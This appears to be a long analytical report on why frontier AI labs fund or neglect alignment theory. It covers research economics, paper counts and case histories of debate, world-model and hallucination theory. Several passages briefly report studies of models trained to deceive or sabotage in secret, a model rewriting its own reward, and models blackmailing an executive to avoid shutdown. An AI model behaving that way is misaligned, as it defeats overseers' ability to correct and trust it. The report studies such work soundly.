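AT&T's income became less secure in 1984, when another antitrust settlement broke up the company. *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (Butler, 2010), a reply to letters about industrial physics, describes the effects. In the 1950s an AT&T product typically lasted about 20 years, and the company could delay an innovation until it was sure of an adequate return. By 1996 the typical product cycle had shrunk to about six months. Competition brought inventions to market much faster, but they became more incremental, and the laboratory's new owner, Lucent, could not afford as much research as the monopoly had.

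Other corporate laboratories also shrank. In *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (2020), Arora, Belenzon, Patacconi and Suh report that research fell from about 30 percent of American business R&D in 1985 to less than 20 percent in 2015, while development grew. In the 1960s, DuPont published more papers in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined. Large companies have since left more research to universities and start-ups.

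Arora and his coauthors argue that this division of labor has a drawback, because university research is often not in a form that companies can readily turn into products. The old corporate laboratories could assemble people from many disciplines to work on a practical problem, and neither start-ups nor university licensing offices have fully replaced them. Alignment theory could face a similar problem if it moved entirely outside AI companies. Academics might prove theorems without knowing which assumptions hold for the latest models, and the engineers who could tell them might never read the proofs.

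Frontier labs resemble Bell Labs in some respects. There are only a few of them, and each sells general-purpose models to customers in many industries, which makes them the kind of broad firm that Nelson considered an exception to underinvestment in basic research.

The labs' competitive position is closer to AT&T's after 1984. They release new models every few months, their customers can switch to a rival, and no regulator guarantees that they will recover their research spending. The industry is concentrated, but its members compete hard, so they lack the protection that AT&T had before then, and each lab still captures only part of a theorem's value.

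Competitors can partly overcome this problem by paying for research together. Butler describes microchip companies funding university research through consortia such as the Semiconductor Research Corporation. The research is "precompetitive," meaning it improves the whole industry's products without giving one company an advantage. Every member can use the results without paying royalties. Alignment theory would suit this arrangement, since a published theorem gives the company that produced it little advantage.

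Of the leading labs, Google DeepMind has been funded most like Bell Labs, because its parent company earns large profits from search advertising. But those profits depend on Google keeping its users, and chatbots now compete for them. If the *Financial Times* report about DeepMind's stricter publication rules is right, even a lab with a rich parent becomes less willing to share its research when competition threatens the parent's business.

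## Publication counts: which safety research frontier labs do

Frontier labs compete hard for customers, so we would expect them to favor safety research that helps their own products, and their publications broadly fit this. Labs have published many papers on training models with human ratings and on what happens inside models, but very few on agent theory. But rivals can read all of these papers, so the benefit to rivals can't fully explain why labs publish so little theory.

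### The papers of 2022 to 2024

Delaney and colleagues collected the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They looked through the companies' websites and searched an online archive for papers with safety-related words in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They found 80 papers and put each in the category that fit it best.

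| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability (understanding a model's internals) | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness (behaving well on unusual inputs) | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or behavior | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | 3% |
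| Model organisms (models deliberately given a flaw) | 1 | 1% |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | 0% |

Safety by design includes work besides agent theory, such as proposals to model AI closely on the human brain, so at most two of the 80 papers were about agent theory.

Delaney and colleagues then judged each category against three incentives: reputation, regulation and usefulness. Training on human feedback does well on all three because it makes a chatbot less likely to insult people, less likely to explain how to commit crimes, and better at working out what users want.

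Safety by design does badly on all three. The public pays little attention to speculative long-term research. Governments can't order a company to make a theoretical breakthrough, though they might one day require companies to use one. The research is also unlikely to improve products soon, because current training methods still work well and a system with a proof of safety might at first be less capable than its competitors. Delaney and colleagues therefore didn't expect the labs to become much more interested in it.

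None of these reasons involves competitors, which the study mentions mainly as a reason to keep finished research secret. If its analysis is right, labs would have little reason to work on safety by design even if they could keep all the results to themselves.

The analysis deliberately leaves out what the companies' leaders and staff care about. The founders of all three labs wanted to reduce the risks of AI, but Delaney and colleagues could not tell which research the founders would therefore choose, and thought profit might matter more as the stakes grew.

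### Problems with the count

The safety by design category contains only two papers, so one labeling decision can halve its count. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at DeepMind, commented on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study. He pointed out that a language model had labeled *Discovering Agents*, a DeepMind paper on how to define an agent, as interpretability. Delaney replied that the model's labels were provisional and that the team had moved the paper to safety by design.

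Conmy also estimated that about half of DeepMind's interpretability work was missing from the data. Conmy listed three missing papers and two more that would count under a broad definition. Adding all five would raise interpretability from 24 to 28 percent of the total and leave safety by design between 2 and 3 percent. Delaney declined to add them because neither of the study's two searches had found them, and adding papers for only one company would be inconsistent.

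Searching by title probably works worst for theory papers. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on the safety of interacting AI systems, although DeepMind had published tests of how AI agents cooperate. They explain that some of these papers had titles, such as "Melting Pot 2.0", that contained none of their search terms. A similar search could miss the theory paper "General agents contain world models", whose title also has no obvious safety term.

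The count also excludes unpublished work. Delaney and colleagues think this omission matters most for robustness, because a paper about resisting attacks can help attackers. It probably matters less for theory.

Stein-Perlman calls counting papers crude because it ignores their quality, and one important proof could be worth more than a dozen minor experiments. Counting also ignores cost. Theorists need little computing power, so theory's share of the labs' safety spending may be even smaller than its share of their papers.

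### A forecast about deliberately flawed models

We can now check Delaney and colleagues' predictions that labs would keep neglecting three areas: safety by design, interacting AI systems, and model organisms. In a model organisms study published in January 2024, for example, Anthropic trained models to act maliciously in secret and found that some of the deception survived safety training.

The forecast was plausible for several reasons. News that a company was building deceptive AI might alarm the public. The results might give governments a reason to regulate, and a company that knew about a danger might be easier to sue for negligence. Findings about a small, deliberately flawed model also seemed unlikely to improve a product. But Delaney and colleagues added that Anthropic had pioneered this research and might continue it anyway.

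Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists about 55 posts from January 2025 to July 2026, and at least seven describe deliberately flawed models. In March 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective to study how well auditors could find such objectives. In November 2025, it tested lie detectors on a collection of dishonest models. In March 2026, it released AuditBench, which tests auditing methods on 56 models with hidden behaviors.

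Seven posts in 55 and one paper in 80 aren't directly comparable, so they don't establish a large increase. The blog includes informal notes, and Anthropic's interpretability team publishes elsewhere. The earlier figure also depends on strict sorting. For example, Delaney and colleagues use the heading of power-seeking to discuss a 2024 experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward, while noting that it overlaps with model organisms.

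AI safety researchers use the term "model organism" loosely. *On model organisms*, an essay by a member of the AI safety group Arcadia Impact, points out that biologists use it for species such as the lab mouse, which they study because it is convenient and well understood. The AuditBench models are more like mice bred to get cancer. According to the essay, such models probably don't closely resemble a model that became deceptive by accident.

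The evidence on OpenAI and DeepMind is weaker. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers the year to November 2025 and lists 13 outputs from OpenAI. They include work on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave in other ways. This is close to a model organism. The review also lists 14 outputs from DeepMind, but none has a title that suggests a model organism. The forecast was therefore wrong about Anthropic, partly wrong about OpenAI, and possibly right about DeepMind.

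One reason it failed is that deliberately flawed models turned out to be useful for testing auditors. An auditor who can't find a flaw that a colleague planted probably can't find one that arose by accident. In January 2026, Anthropic published a test of whether its pre-release checks would catch models it had trained to sabotage the company.

Fear of regulation also seems to have been weaker than expected, at least at Anthropic. In 2025 the company described an experiment in which models in a fictional office blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment science team saying the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The experiment put ordinary models in a contrived situation, so they were not model organisms in the strict sense, but a company that feared regulation would have had the same reason to avoid it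 as to avoid research on model organisms.

Other predictions were more accurate. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on control, but they saw nothing in the labs' incentives to prevent such papers and expected more of them if outsiders showed that the approach was promising. Arb Research now lists control teams at both Anthropic and DeepMind. The record is mixed on interacting AI systems, since Anthropic reported in April 2026 that teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

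The forecast about safety by design has been right so far, at least on Anthropic's blog. None of its summaries from 2025 and 2026 mentions a theorem about agents. A few posts are conceptual, such as one that compares an AI assistant to a character in a story, but they concern existing models. The team that runs the blog describes its work as machine-learning research, so a theorem would be unusual there.

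Delaney and colleagues considered sensible incentives, but they could not tell from outside how strong each one was, and they may have been wrong about the direction of regulation's effect on Anthropic. A prediction that labs will keep neglecting theory could fail in the same way. It would probably fail only if theory had a practical use, as flawed models do for auditors, or if a lab's leaders believed in theory.

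### Later counts

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted more papers over a longer period. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025, and used an AI model to identify 1,178 on safety or reliability. When they credited each institution by its share of each paper's authors, these made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'.

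The companies concentrated on aligning models and testing them, mostly before release. Only 4 percent of their papers dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6 percent at the universities. After the same adjustment, six company papers were about effects on behavior such as persuasion or flattery.

Strauss and colleagues complain that companies prefer "theoretical" research, by which they mean laboratory studies of models in isolation, not proofs. Their data provide little evidence about agent theory because they found most of the papers by searching for terms such as "language model" and "GPT", which may not appear in a theorem about agents in general.

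They argue that the gap exists because companies have financial and reputational reasons to play down the problems their products cause. A company that studied whether its chatbot was addictive might produce evidence for people who want to sue it. Research on such harms is another kind of safety research that labs neglect for reasons unrelated to whether competitors could use the results.

The study also found that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at DeepMind. Secrecy may be one cause, and another is that DeepMind changed from a pure research lab into the developer of Google's Gemini models. A fall in published theory could therefore mean that a lab had kept its theorists' work secret or had moved them to other projects.

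Arb Research's review is more useful for comparing theory with other work, although it covers the whole field, not only the labs. Arb estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at companies, work on adjusting models' behavior through training. The review lists 44 outputs and 50 to 100 full-time researchers for sparse coding, a branch of interpretability that tries to break a model's internal activity into understandable pieces.

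It lists 10 outputs for agent foundations. Three related programs had 20 more outputs and between 5 and 23 full-time researchers in total. One studies how minds form concepts, another seeks a mathematical theory of learning agents, and the third asks how a system could modify itself without changing its goals. Very few people therefore work on theory, though they produce a fair number of papers and essays for such a small group.

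These figures are rough. The reviewers say they spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the topics. According to the review's *Methodology* page, a paper's omission is not strong evidence that it is unimportant. The 14 outputs listed for DeepMind, for instance, omit the world-model theorem, probably the clearest example of agent theory from a lab that year. The review has about 800 links, up from 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, but the reviewers searched harder each time and think the field is growing by only about 20 percent a year.

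Growth in AI research as a whole also makes raw counts misleading. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, accepted 1,898 papers in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025, so the number of safety papers there could have doubled while their share fell. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten major conferences, including NeurIPS, between 2020 and 2025. It sorts papers by conference, not by employer, so it can't show which came from frontier labs.

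### Safety research that pays for itself

In AI safety, an "alignment tax" is the money, time or performance a company gives up to make a system aligned. An "alignment windfall" is a safety method that also increases profits within a year or so. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on human ratings.

RLHF starts with people comparing pairs of answers from a language model and choosing the one they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. In the usual version, if two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

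1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

The probability is 50 percent if the scores are equal and about 73 percent if the first answer scores one point higher. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of this method in 2017, and any company could copy it. Labs kept paying to improve it because it made their chatbots much easier to use and less likely to embarrass the company. In terms of the four-lab example, the private benefit was large enough to outweigh the help to rivals. This benefit helps explain why human feedback accounts for 39 percent of the papers from 2022 to 2024. Conmy thought the study defined that category very broadly, so some of those papers may be closer to product development than to safety.

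The category also includes research with no quick payoff, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question and a human judges who is right. This method might help people supervise systems that know more than they do. Arb Research names Google as a funder of debate, so at least one lab pays for some work of this kind, although Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on RLHF and not pursue slower ideas.

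RLHF became a windfall partly by luck. In 2017, a manager who funded only research with an obvious use in products might have turned it down. Nelson described this kind of unpredictable benefit in 1959. Agent theory might also produce a windfall, but a lab has to decide whether to fund it before anyone knows.

A windfall can also leave part of the safety problem unsolved. RLHF depends on raters recognizing good answers, which will get harder as models take on work the raters don't understand. Once customers are satisfied, a lab has less commercial reason to fix what remains.

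### Why labs fund interpretability but little theory

Interpretability is a useful comparison because its published results are as easy to share as theorems. Anthropic has publicly released some of its tools for tracing how a model arrives at an answer, so at least one lab pays for some research that its competitors can use.

Despite this comparison, the benefit to rivals may still matter, because a benefit of the same size can stop a lab from funding one project but not another. Suppose an interpretability project and a theory project each cost $2 million, and each would help rivals enough to cost the lab another $500,000 in lost profits. If the interpretability project is worth $4 million to the lab, the lab funds it. If the theory project is worth $2.2 million, the lab declines, although it would have funded the project if it could have kept the results from its rivals.

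If the theory project were worth only $1 million to the lab, it would decline to fund the project even with exclusive rights to the results. We can't tell from publication counts which of these situations the labs are in.

Interpretability is probably worth more to a lab than alignment theory. Delaney and colleagues suggest that it can help engineers improve their models, prepare a company for laws that require AI decisions to be explainable, and impress researchers the company wants to hire. A lab also keeps part of the benefit after publishing, because rivals can't apply the method to a model whose weights they don't have. A lab that proves a theorem about all agents gets no such advantage.

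One company's preferences also affect the counts. Anthropic wrote about two-thirds of the interpretability papers in the 2022 to 2024 count, or fewer if we include the DeepMind papers that Conmy listed. Delaney and colleagues say this may reflect Anthropic's history and values more than any general incentive. The counts might look quite different if its founders had cared as much about agent theory as about interpretability.

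Several other explanations for the scarcity of theory are compatible with the counts:

- **The payoff is too distant.** According to Arb Research, leaders at several labs have given dates between 2027 and 2035 for AI that can do all AI research by itself. Someone who believes this has little reason to start a 15-year program, and may expect AI to do the theory more cheaply later.

- **Theory has little use in products.** This could be true even if the theory were finished tomorrow. A proof that no test can rule out a certain kind of failure would be important for safety, but it wouldn't make a chatbot better.

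- **Managers doubt that theory will work.** The best evidence for this comes from outside the labs. Delaney and colleagues note that MIRI moved away from agent foundations because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Since MIRI sells nothing, it did not stop for fear of helping competitors.

- **Theory is hard to judge.** In April 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had beaten human researchers on a problem about training a strong model with a weaker one's supervision. Anthropic (2026) cautioned that progress is harder to verify on most alignment research. It was talking about AI researchers, but a manager deciding whom to fund has a similar problem. Even after a mathematician has checked a proof, the manager still has to decide whether its definitions describe the right systems.

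Interpretability gives managers clearer feedback. In 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool in the field, after disappointing results on practical tasks. The team had changed its opinion of how useful the tool was, but rivals could use the published research just as easily as before.

Figures for the whole field also suggest that rivalry between companies isn't the main cause. University researchers and nonprofits don't lose sales when someone else uses their results, yet the field does much more interpretability than agent theory. This evidence is imperfect because the labs influence what outsiders study. For example, a student who hopes to work at Anthropic has a good reason to choose interpretability.

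### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Better data could help, because the explanations predict different behavior.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Rivals would benefit | Labs do much more theory in secret than in public, or pay for it when rivals share the cost |
| The payoff is distant | Labs also avoid slow experiments, but fund theory that gives quick results |
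| Theory has little use in products | Labs fund a line of theory soon after someone turns it into a tool or a regulator requires it |
| Managers doubt it will work | Managers would decline to pay even for exclusive rights to the results |
| Theory is hard to judge | Labs fund more theory when outside experts assess the proposals |

The labs already have some of this evidence. Staff lists would show how many people work on unpublished theory, and records of rejected proposals might show managers' reasons. DeepMind's stricter publication rules also offer a test. If fear of helping rivals had been the main obstacle to theory, the company should have become more willing to do it once the rules made results easier to keep private.

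A confidential survey might be the simplest way to learn more. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh surveyed more than a thousand industrial laboratories, and there are far fewer frontier labs. Researchers could describe a specific theory project to each lab's managers and ask how much they would pay for it under three conditions: if everyone could use the results, if only their own lab could, and if a trusted expert had assured them the project would succeed. A large difference between the first two answers would suggest that labs spend less because rivals would benefit. If only the expert's assurance made much difference, patents and secrecy would do little to increase spending.

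## Case histories of theory produced inside labs

Frontier labs publish a little theory. The histories of four examples show who paid for the work, who used it, and what the lab that employed the theorists got in return. In all four cases a lab paid for the theory and released it, so the histories suggest why labs sometimes do this. We can't use them to estimate how much theory is missing, because work that nobody funded left no papers to study.

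### Debate, from OpenAI to the British government

Training on human ratings stops working once the raters can't tell good answers from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written while all three worked at OpenAI, proposed a remedy. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal relies on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose two systems, Alice and Bob, are asked where to go on vacation, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge then needs to know only whether Bob is right about passports, rather than everything about both places.

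To study debate mathematically, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question. On its own, this judge can answer only easy questions. If one AI gives it an answer with evidence, it can also settle questions whose evidence is easy to check. They showed that with two perfect debaters, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe this class is much larger than the set of questions the judge can settle with one AI's help.

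Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, perhaps 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to the second. Alice splits that half again, and after about seven rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks. For a range up to a trillion, the debate would need only about 40 rounds.

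The theorem assumes perfect play, which can require unlimited computing power. Bob, for example, has to know which half is wrong, and he may have to count the primes himself to find out. Irving and colleagues described the mathematical results as "analogies only" and expected to learn from experiments whether debate works with people. They ran one small experiment, in which two AI agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a program that had to identify the digit. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

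Irving later moved to Google DeepMind, where he worked with Brown-Cohen and Piliouras on *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They designed debate rules under which the honest AI needs only a reasonable amount of computing power, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. One AI writes out every step of its reasoning, including steps that depend on human judgment. The other points to a step it considers wrong, and a person checks only that part. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the reasoning is. If a model drafted a legal contract, for example, a human rater would see only a few sentences of it, even if it were ten thousand pages long.

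The 2023 result also covers human judges who don't always give the same answer. DeepMind published a version of that proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The main limitation is that the AI must write out a complete argument that a person could in principle check. For a large computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece works.

The 2018 version avoided this work by letting the debaters examine only the part in dispute, but it had another weakness. In 2020 Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, reported that a dishonest debater could break an easy question into subclaims that nobody could check. The honest debater might know that the conclusion is false, and therefore that one of its ten subclaims must be false, without being able to tell which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

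In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have Bob estimate the probability that each subclaim is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low. If Bob gives each of the ten subclaims a 90 percent chance, and they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only 35 percent. Alice can't win reliably unless she can show that a particular estimate is wrong. The paper proves that an honest Bob, with a similar amount of computation to hers, can win on average against a dishonest Alice.

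This protection makes some true claims harder to defend. Suppose Alice's argument needs 100 independent subclaims to be true. If Bob lowers each probability from 100 to 99 percent, the chance that all of them are true falls to 37 percent. An argument that needs only 60 of the 100 to be true would survive. Alice is therefore sure to win only if she can find a "stable" argument, one that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn. If no stable argument exists, the procedure may reject a correct answer, but it still protects against false ones.

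The first version of this paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three university computer scientists, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error and are now coauthors. DeepMind and the British government could not have gotten this help if they had kept the result secret. A lab that relied on an unpublished proof might have trained models based on a false theorem.

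Several institutions paid for the theory of debate in turn. OpenAI employed all three inventors, and DeepMind employed everyone who wrote the 2023 paper. Irving did the later work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with two coauthors still at DeepMind and the others at Berkeley and the University of Texas. Irving has since moved to the nonprofit Resolution. DeepMind kept paying for some of the work after the government began to, but we don't know whether it would have paid for more if the government had paid for less.

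Others have used the results freely. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK institute, outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops related procedures that need one AI instead of two. Australia's government funded *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), produced with the country's AI safety institute. Anthropic, a direct rival that Amodei co-founded after leaving OpenAI, also benefited. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman described a debate project with a collaborator at Anthropic and acknowledged a "big debt" to earlier work, including the OpenAI paper.

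Anyone could read the 2018 paper, but the idea still spread more slowly than might be expected. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the earlier theory of how to design debates consisted mainly of that paper and the one from 2023, and Irving was an author of both. Perhaps few other people were interested, or perhaps extending the work required knowledge that was hard to get from the paper. In either case, DeepMind gained more by employing Irving than by reading his work, and OpenAI lost this advantage when he left.

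OpenAI's other gains are harder to identify. With this paper, the company originated a well-known approach to alignment, which may have helped it recruit. None of these papers shows that debate won a lab any customers. But OpenAI probably lost few customers when rivals used debate, since the theory did not directly improve a competing product.

### World models at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's world-model theorem is further from any product than debate is. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent able to achieve many different goals must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings, and that one can recover that model from the agent's choices.

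The proof extracts information from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 70 percent of the time. We give it a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways, by having the door open at most *k* times in ten presses or more than *k* times, and we arrange for its first action to show which it has chosen. A good agent will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 6 or less, and "at most *k*" when *k* is 7 or more. The value of *k* at which its choice changes tells us that the probability is about 70 percent, even if nobody can interpret the robot's internal workings. Using 100 presses gives a finer estimate. We can reconstruct the rules of the robot's surroundings by repeating this method for every action and situation.

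An agent that handles longer goals well must have a more accurate model. The theorem requires only that the agent succeed at least some fixed fraction as often as the best possible agent. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of each action doesn't have to contain a model.

The other assumptions are stricter. The surroundings have a finite number of states and follow fixed rules, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The original proof also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its surroundings and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Cifuentes extended the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and sometimes choose at random.

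An agent "contains" a model here only in the sense that its behavior encodes the information someone would need to simulate its surroundings. The theorem doesn't identify where in the weights that information is. It could still help with safety, because an inspector might learn what an agent expects to happen before letting it act. Richens and colleagues also suggest using the result to establish limits on what an agent could do in complex surroundings. For example, a system that can't learn an accurate model of a stock market can't reliably achieve long and varied goals there.

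An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), proved that an agent that keeps making good decisions on one task under a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings must have learned a causal model, whatever its training or design. For example, a falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing its needle down doesn't cause rain. An agent that had learned only the correlation would make bad decisions after someone tampered with the barometer. The 2025 theorem instead covers agents with many goals in surroundings whose rules stay fixed.

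Google paid for both theorems, and outsiders soon built on them. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) cites both in studying what an agent must learn to make good decisions under uncertainty. It also cites a 2026 paper on world models co-written by Altair, the essayist who described agent theory as mostly pacing and proving.

Qwen, the AI group at the Chinese competitor Alibaba, has also cited the result. The group trained a language model to predict how software will respond to an AI agent's actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), its paper on the model, presents the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, and uses this to argue that developers have neglected them. This supports the claim that competitors benefit from published theory, in this case for work meant to make agents more capable rather than safer.

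But the benefit to Alibaba may be small. The theorem shows that a capable agent will have learned a world model somehow, which doesn't imply that training one deliberately is the best way to build such an agent. Developers were building world models long before 2025, so the Qwen group might have done the same work without the theorem. A citation in an introduction shows that a result was useful for an argument, which is weaker evidence of benefit than use in the design.

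DeepMind's gain is also unclear. It builds world models, including its Genie systems, which generate interactive virtual environments, so its managers had a reason besides safety to care about the subject. The theorem doesn't improve Genie, but employing people who understand world models this well might. DeepMind would get that benefit whether or not Alibaba read the paper.

### OpenAI's theory of hallucination

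A language model hallucinates when it states something false but plausible, such as a made-up title for a real person's dissertation. Customers dislike this, so a theory of hallucination has commercial use. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that ordinary training would produce such errors even if every statement in the training data were true. Their analysis doesn't depend on the transformer design or on next-word prediction.

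They compare writing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false. A language model can do the sorting if we call a statement true whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that almost never wrote false statements would therefore be good at sorting. If the sorting is hard, the model must make mistakes when it writes. In simplified form,

rate of errors in writing ≥ about 2 × rate of errors in sorting

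Correct birthdays are hard to tell from incorrect ones because no pattern connects birthdays to names. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect a model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong before developers train it further to behave like an assistant. A model can avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know.

Kalai and his coauthors blame the persistence of hallucination partly on benchmarks that reward guessing. Suppose a model can reliably answer 70 of 100 questions and has a 10 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It will score 70 if it answers "I don't know" to the others and about 73 if it guesses. The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, giving one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know", and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for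 a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75 percent, each wrong answer loses three points. A model that guesses would then get about 73 right and 27 wrong and score about −8, while one that answers "I don't know" would still score 70.

Kalai had studied the question earlier with Vempala in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which covers models whose stated probabilities match how often they are right. According to *Innovation* (2026), which builds on this theory, the 2023 framework has no independent notion of truth and counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training documents could have produced it. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination.

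OpenAI paid for much of the 2025 work, along with Georgia Tech, where Santosh Vempala is a professor. All the company's competitors can use it, and OpenAI could benefit if they do, because it can't fix the benchmarks alone. If OpenAI's models were the only ones to admit ignorance, they would score worse on tests that reward guessing, and customers who compare scores might choose a rival. If everyone adopted the new scoring rule, admitting ignorance would no longer put them at this disadvantage. Helping rivals is therefore part of what the lab wants, although in the usual argument it is a drawback of publishing.

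The hallucination paper is unusual for alignment theory because it recommends an industry standard and addresses a complaint that customers make every day. The paper is good evidence that a lab will pay for theory about its products' flaws, but weaker evidence that it will pay for theory about systems that don't exist yet.

Kalai left OpenAI's Safety Systems team in 2026 to found the nonprofit Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) with the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. OpenAI and everyone else can still use the theorems, but OpenAI no longer employs Kalai to extend them. It may keep some access to Kalai, since RESI plans to stay in contact with frontier labs through visiting researchers and speakers.

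### The mathematics OpenAI gave away

In September 2026, OpenAI released for free a proof that mathematicians had sought for about 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The open question was whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether it can "blow up" and reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that blowup can happen. In the proof, a smooth outside force sets a still fluid moving, and a vortex shrinks and spins ever faster.

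About 10,000 AI agents, running on a model unavailable to the public, found the Navier-Stokes proof in 88 hours. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the computing cost millions of dollars. OpenAI published an ordinary write-up and a version in Lean, and said it would not claim the prize.

A second large release, in October, included a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture says, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply but only briefly, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than in the worst case. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension by constructing a new auxiliary equation.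 The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space is needed to turn a needle in every direction. OpenAI obtained the proof on October 18, had a Lean version the next day, and put both online for anyone to use.

None of this is alignment theory, but these theorems are as nonexcludable as any in agent theory, and OpenAI spent millions of dollars to produce one of them. Firms therefore do sometimes pay for results that rivals can use.

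OpenAI has stated one reason for releasing the Navier–Stokes proof, which was "to report on the substantial progress" of its AI. Although the theorem is free, the model that found it is not, so a rival can read the whole proof without gaining the ability to produce the next one. Potential customers, meanwhile, learn that OpenAI's models can do very difficult work. The proof can serve as this kind of advertising only if OpenAI publishes it.

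The dispute over credit fits this explanation. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, summarizes Buckmaster's account of what happened. OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write the paper on its result, but would not accept Alpöge as a coauthor because Anthropic is a competitor. OpenAI was willing to give Anthropic the theorem but not a share of the credit. (Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's drafts, which they had entered into its coding tool. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen the work before its release, but it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped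 improve its models.)

OpenAI's marketing makes the connection with its products more directly. An OpenAI science page places the mathematician Noga Alon's praise for an earlier proof by one of its models next to an offer of free ChatGPT access for academic researchers. In November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced an extension of this program to as many as 200,000 people. Free accounts cost the company money now, but researchers who get used to ChatGPT may persuade their universities to buy it later.

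OpenAI may have had motives besides advertising. It says it began the Navier–Stokes effort to evaluate its new model, after hearing rumors that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Hard unsolved problems make good tests because their answers can't be in the training data. OpenAI's *Our new blog for science* describes faster scientific discovery as one of the best ways to pursue the company's mission of making AI benefit everyone. OpenAI's staff may sincerely believe this. But testing a model doesn't require publishing the results, and the mission doesn't explain why OpenAI refused to share credit with an employee of Anthropic.

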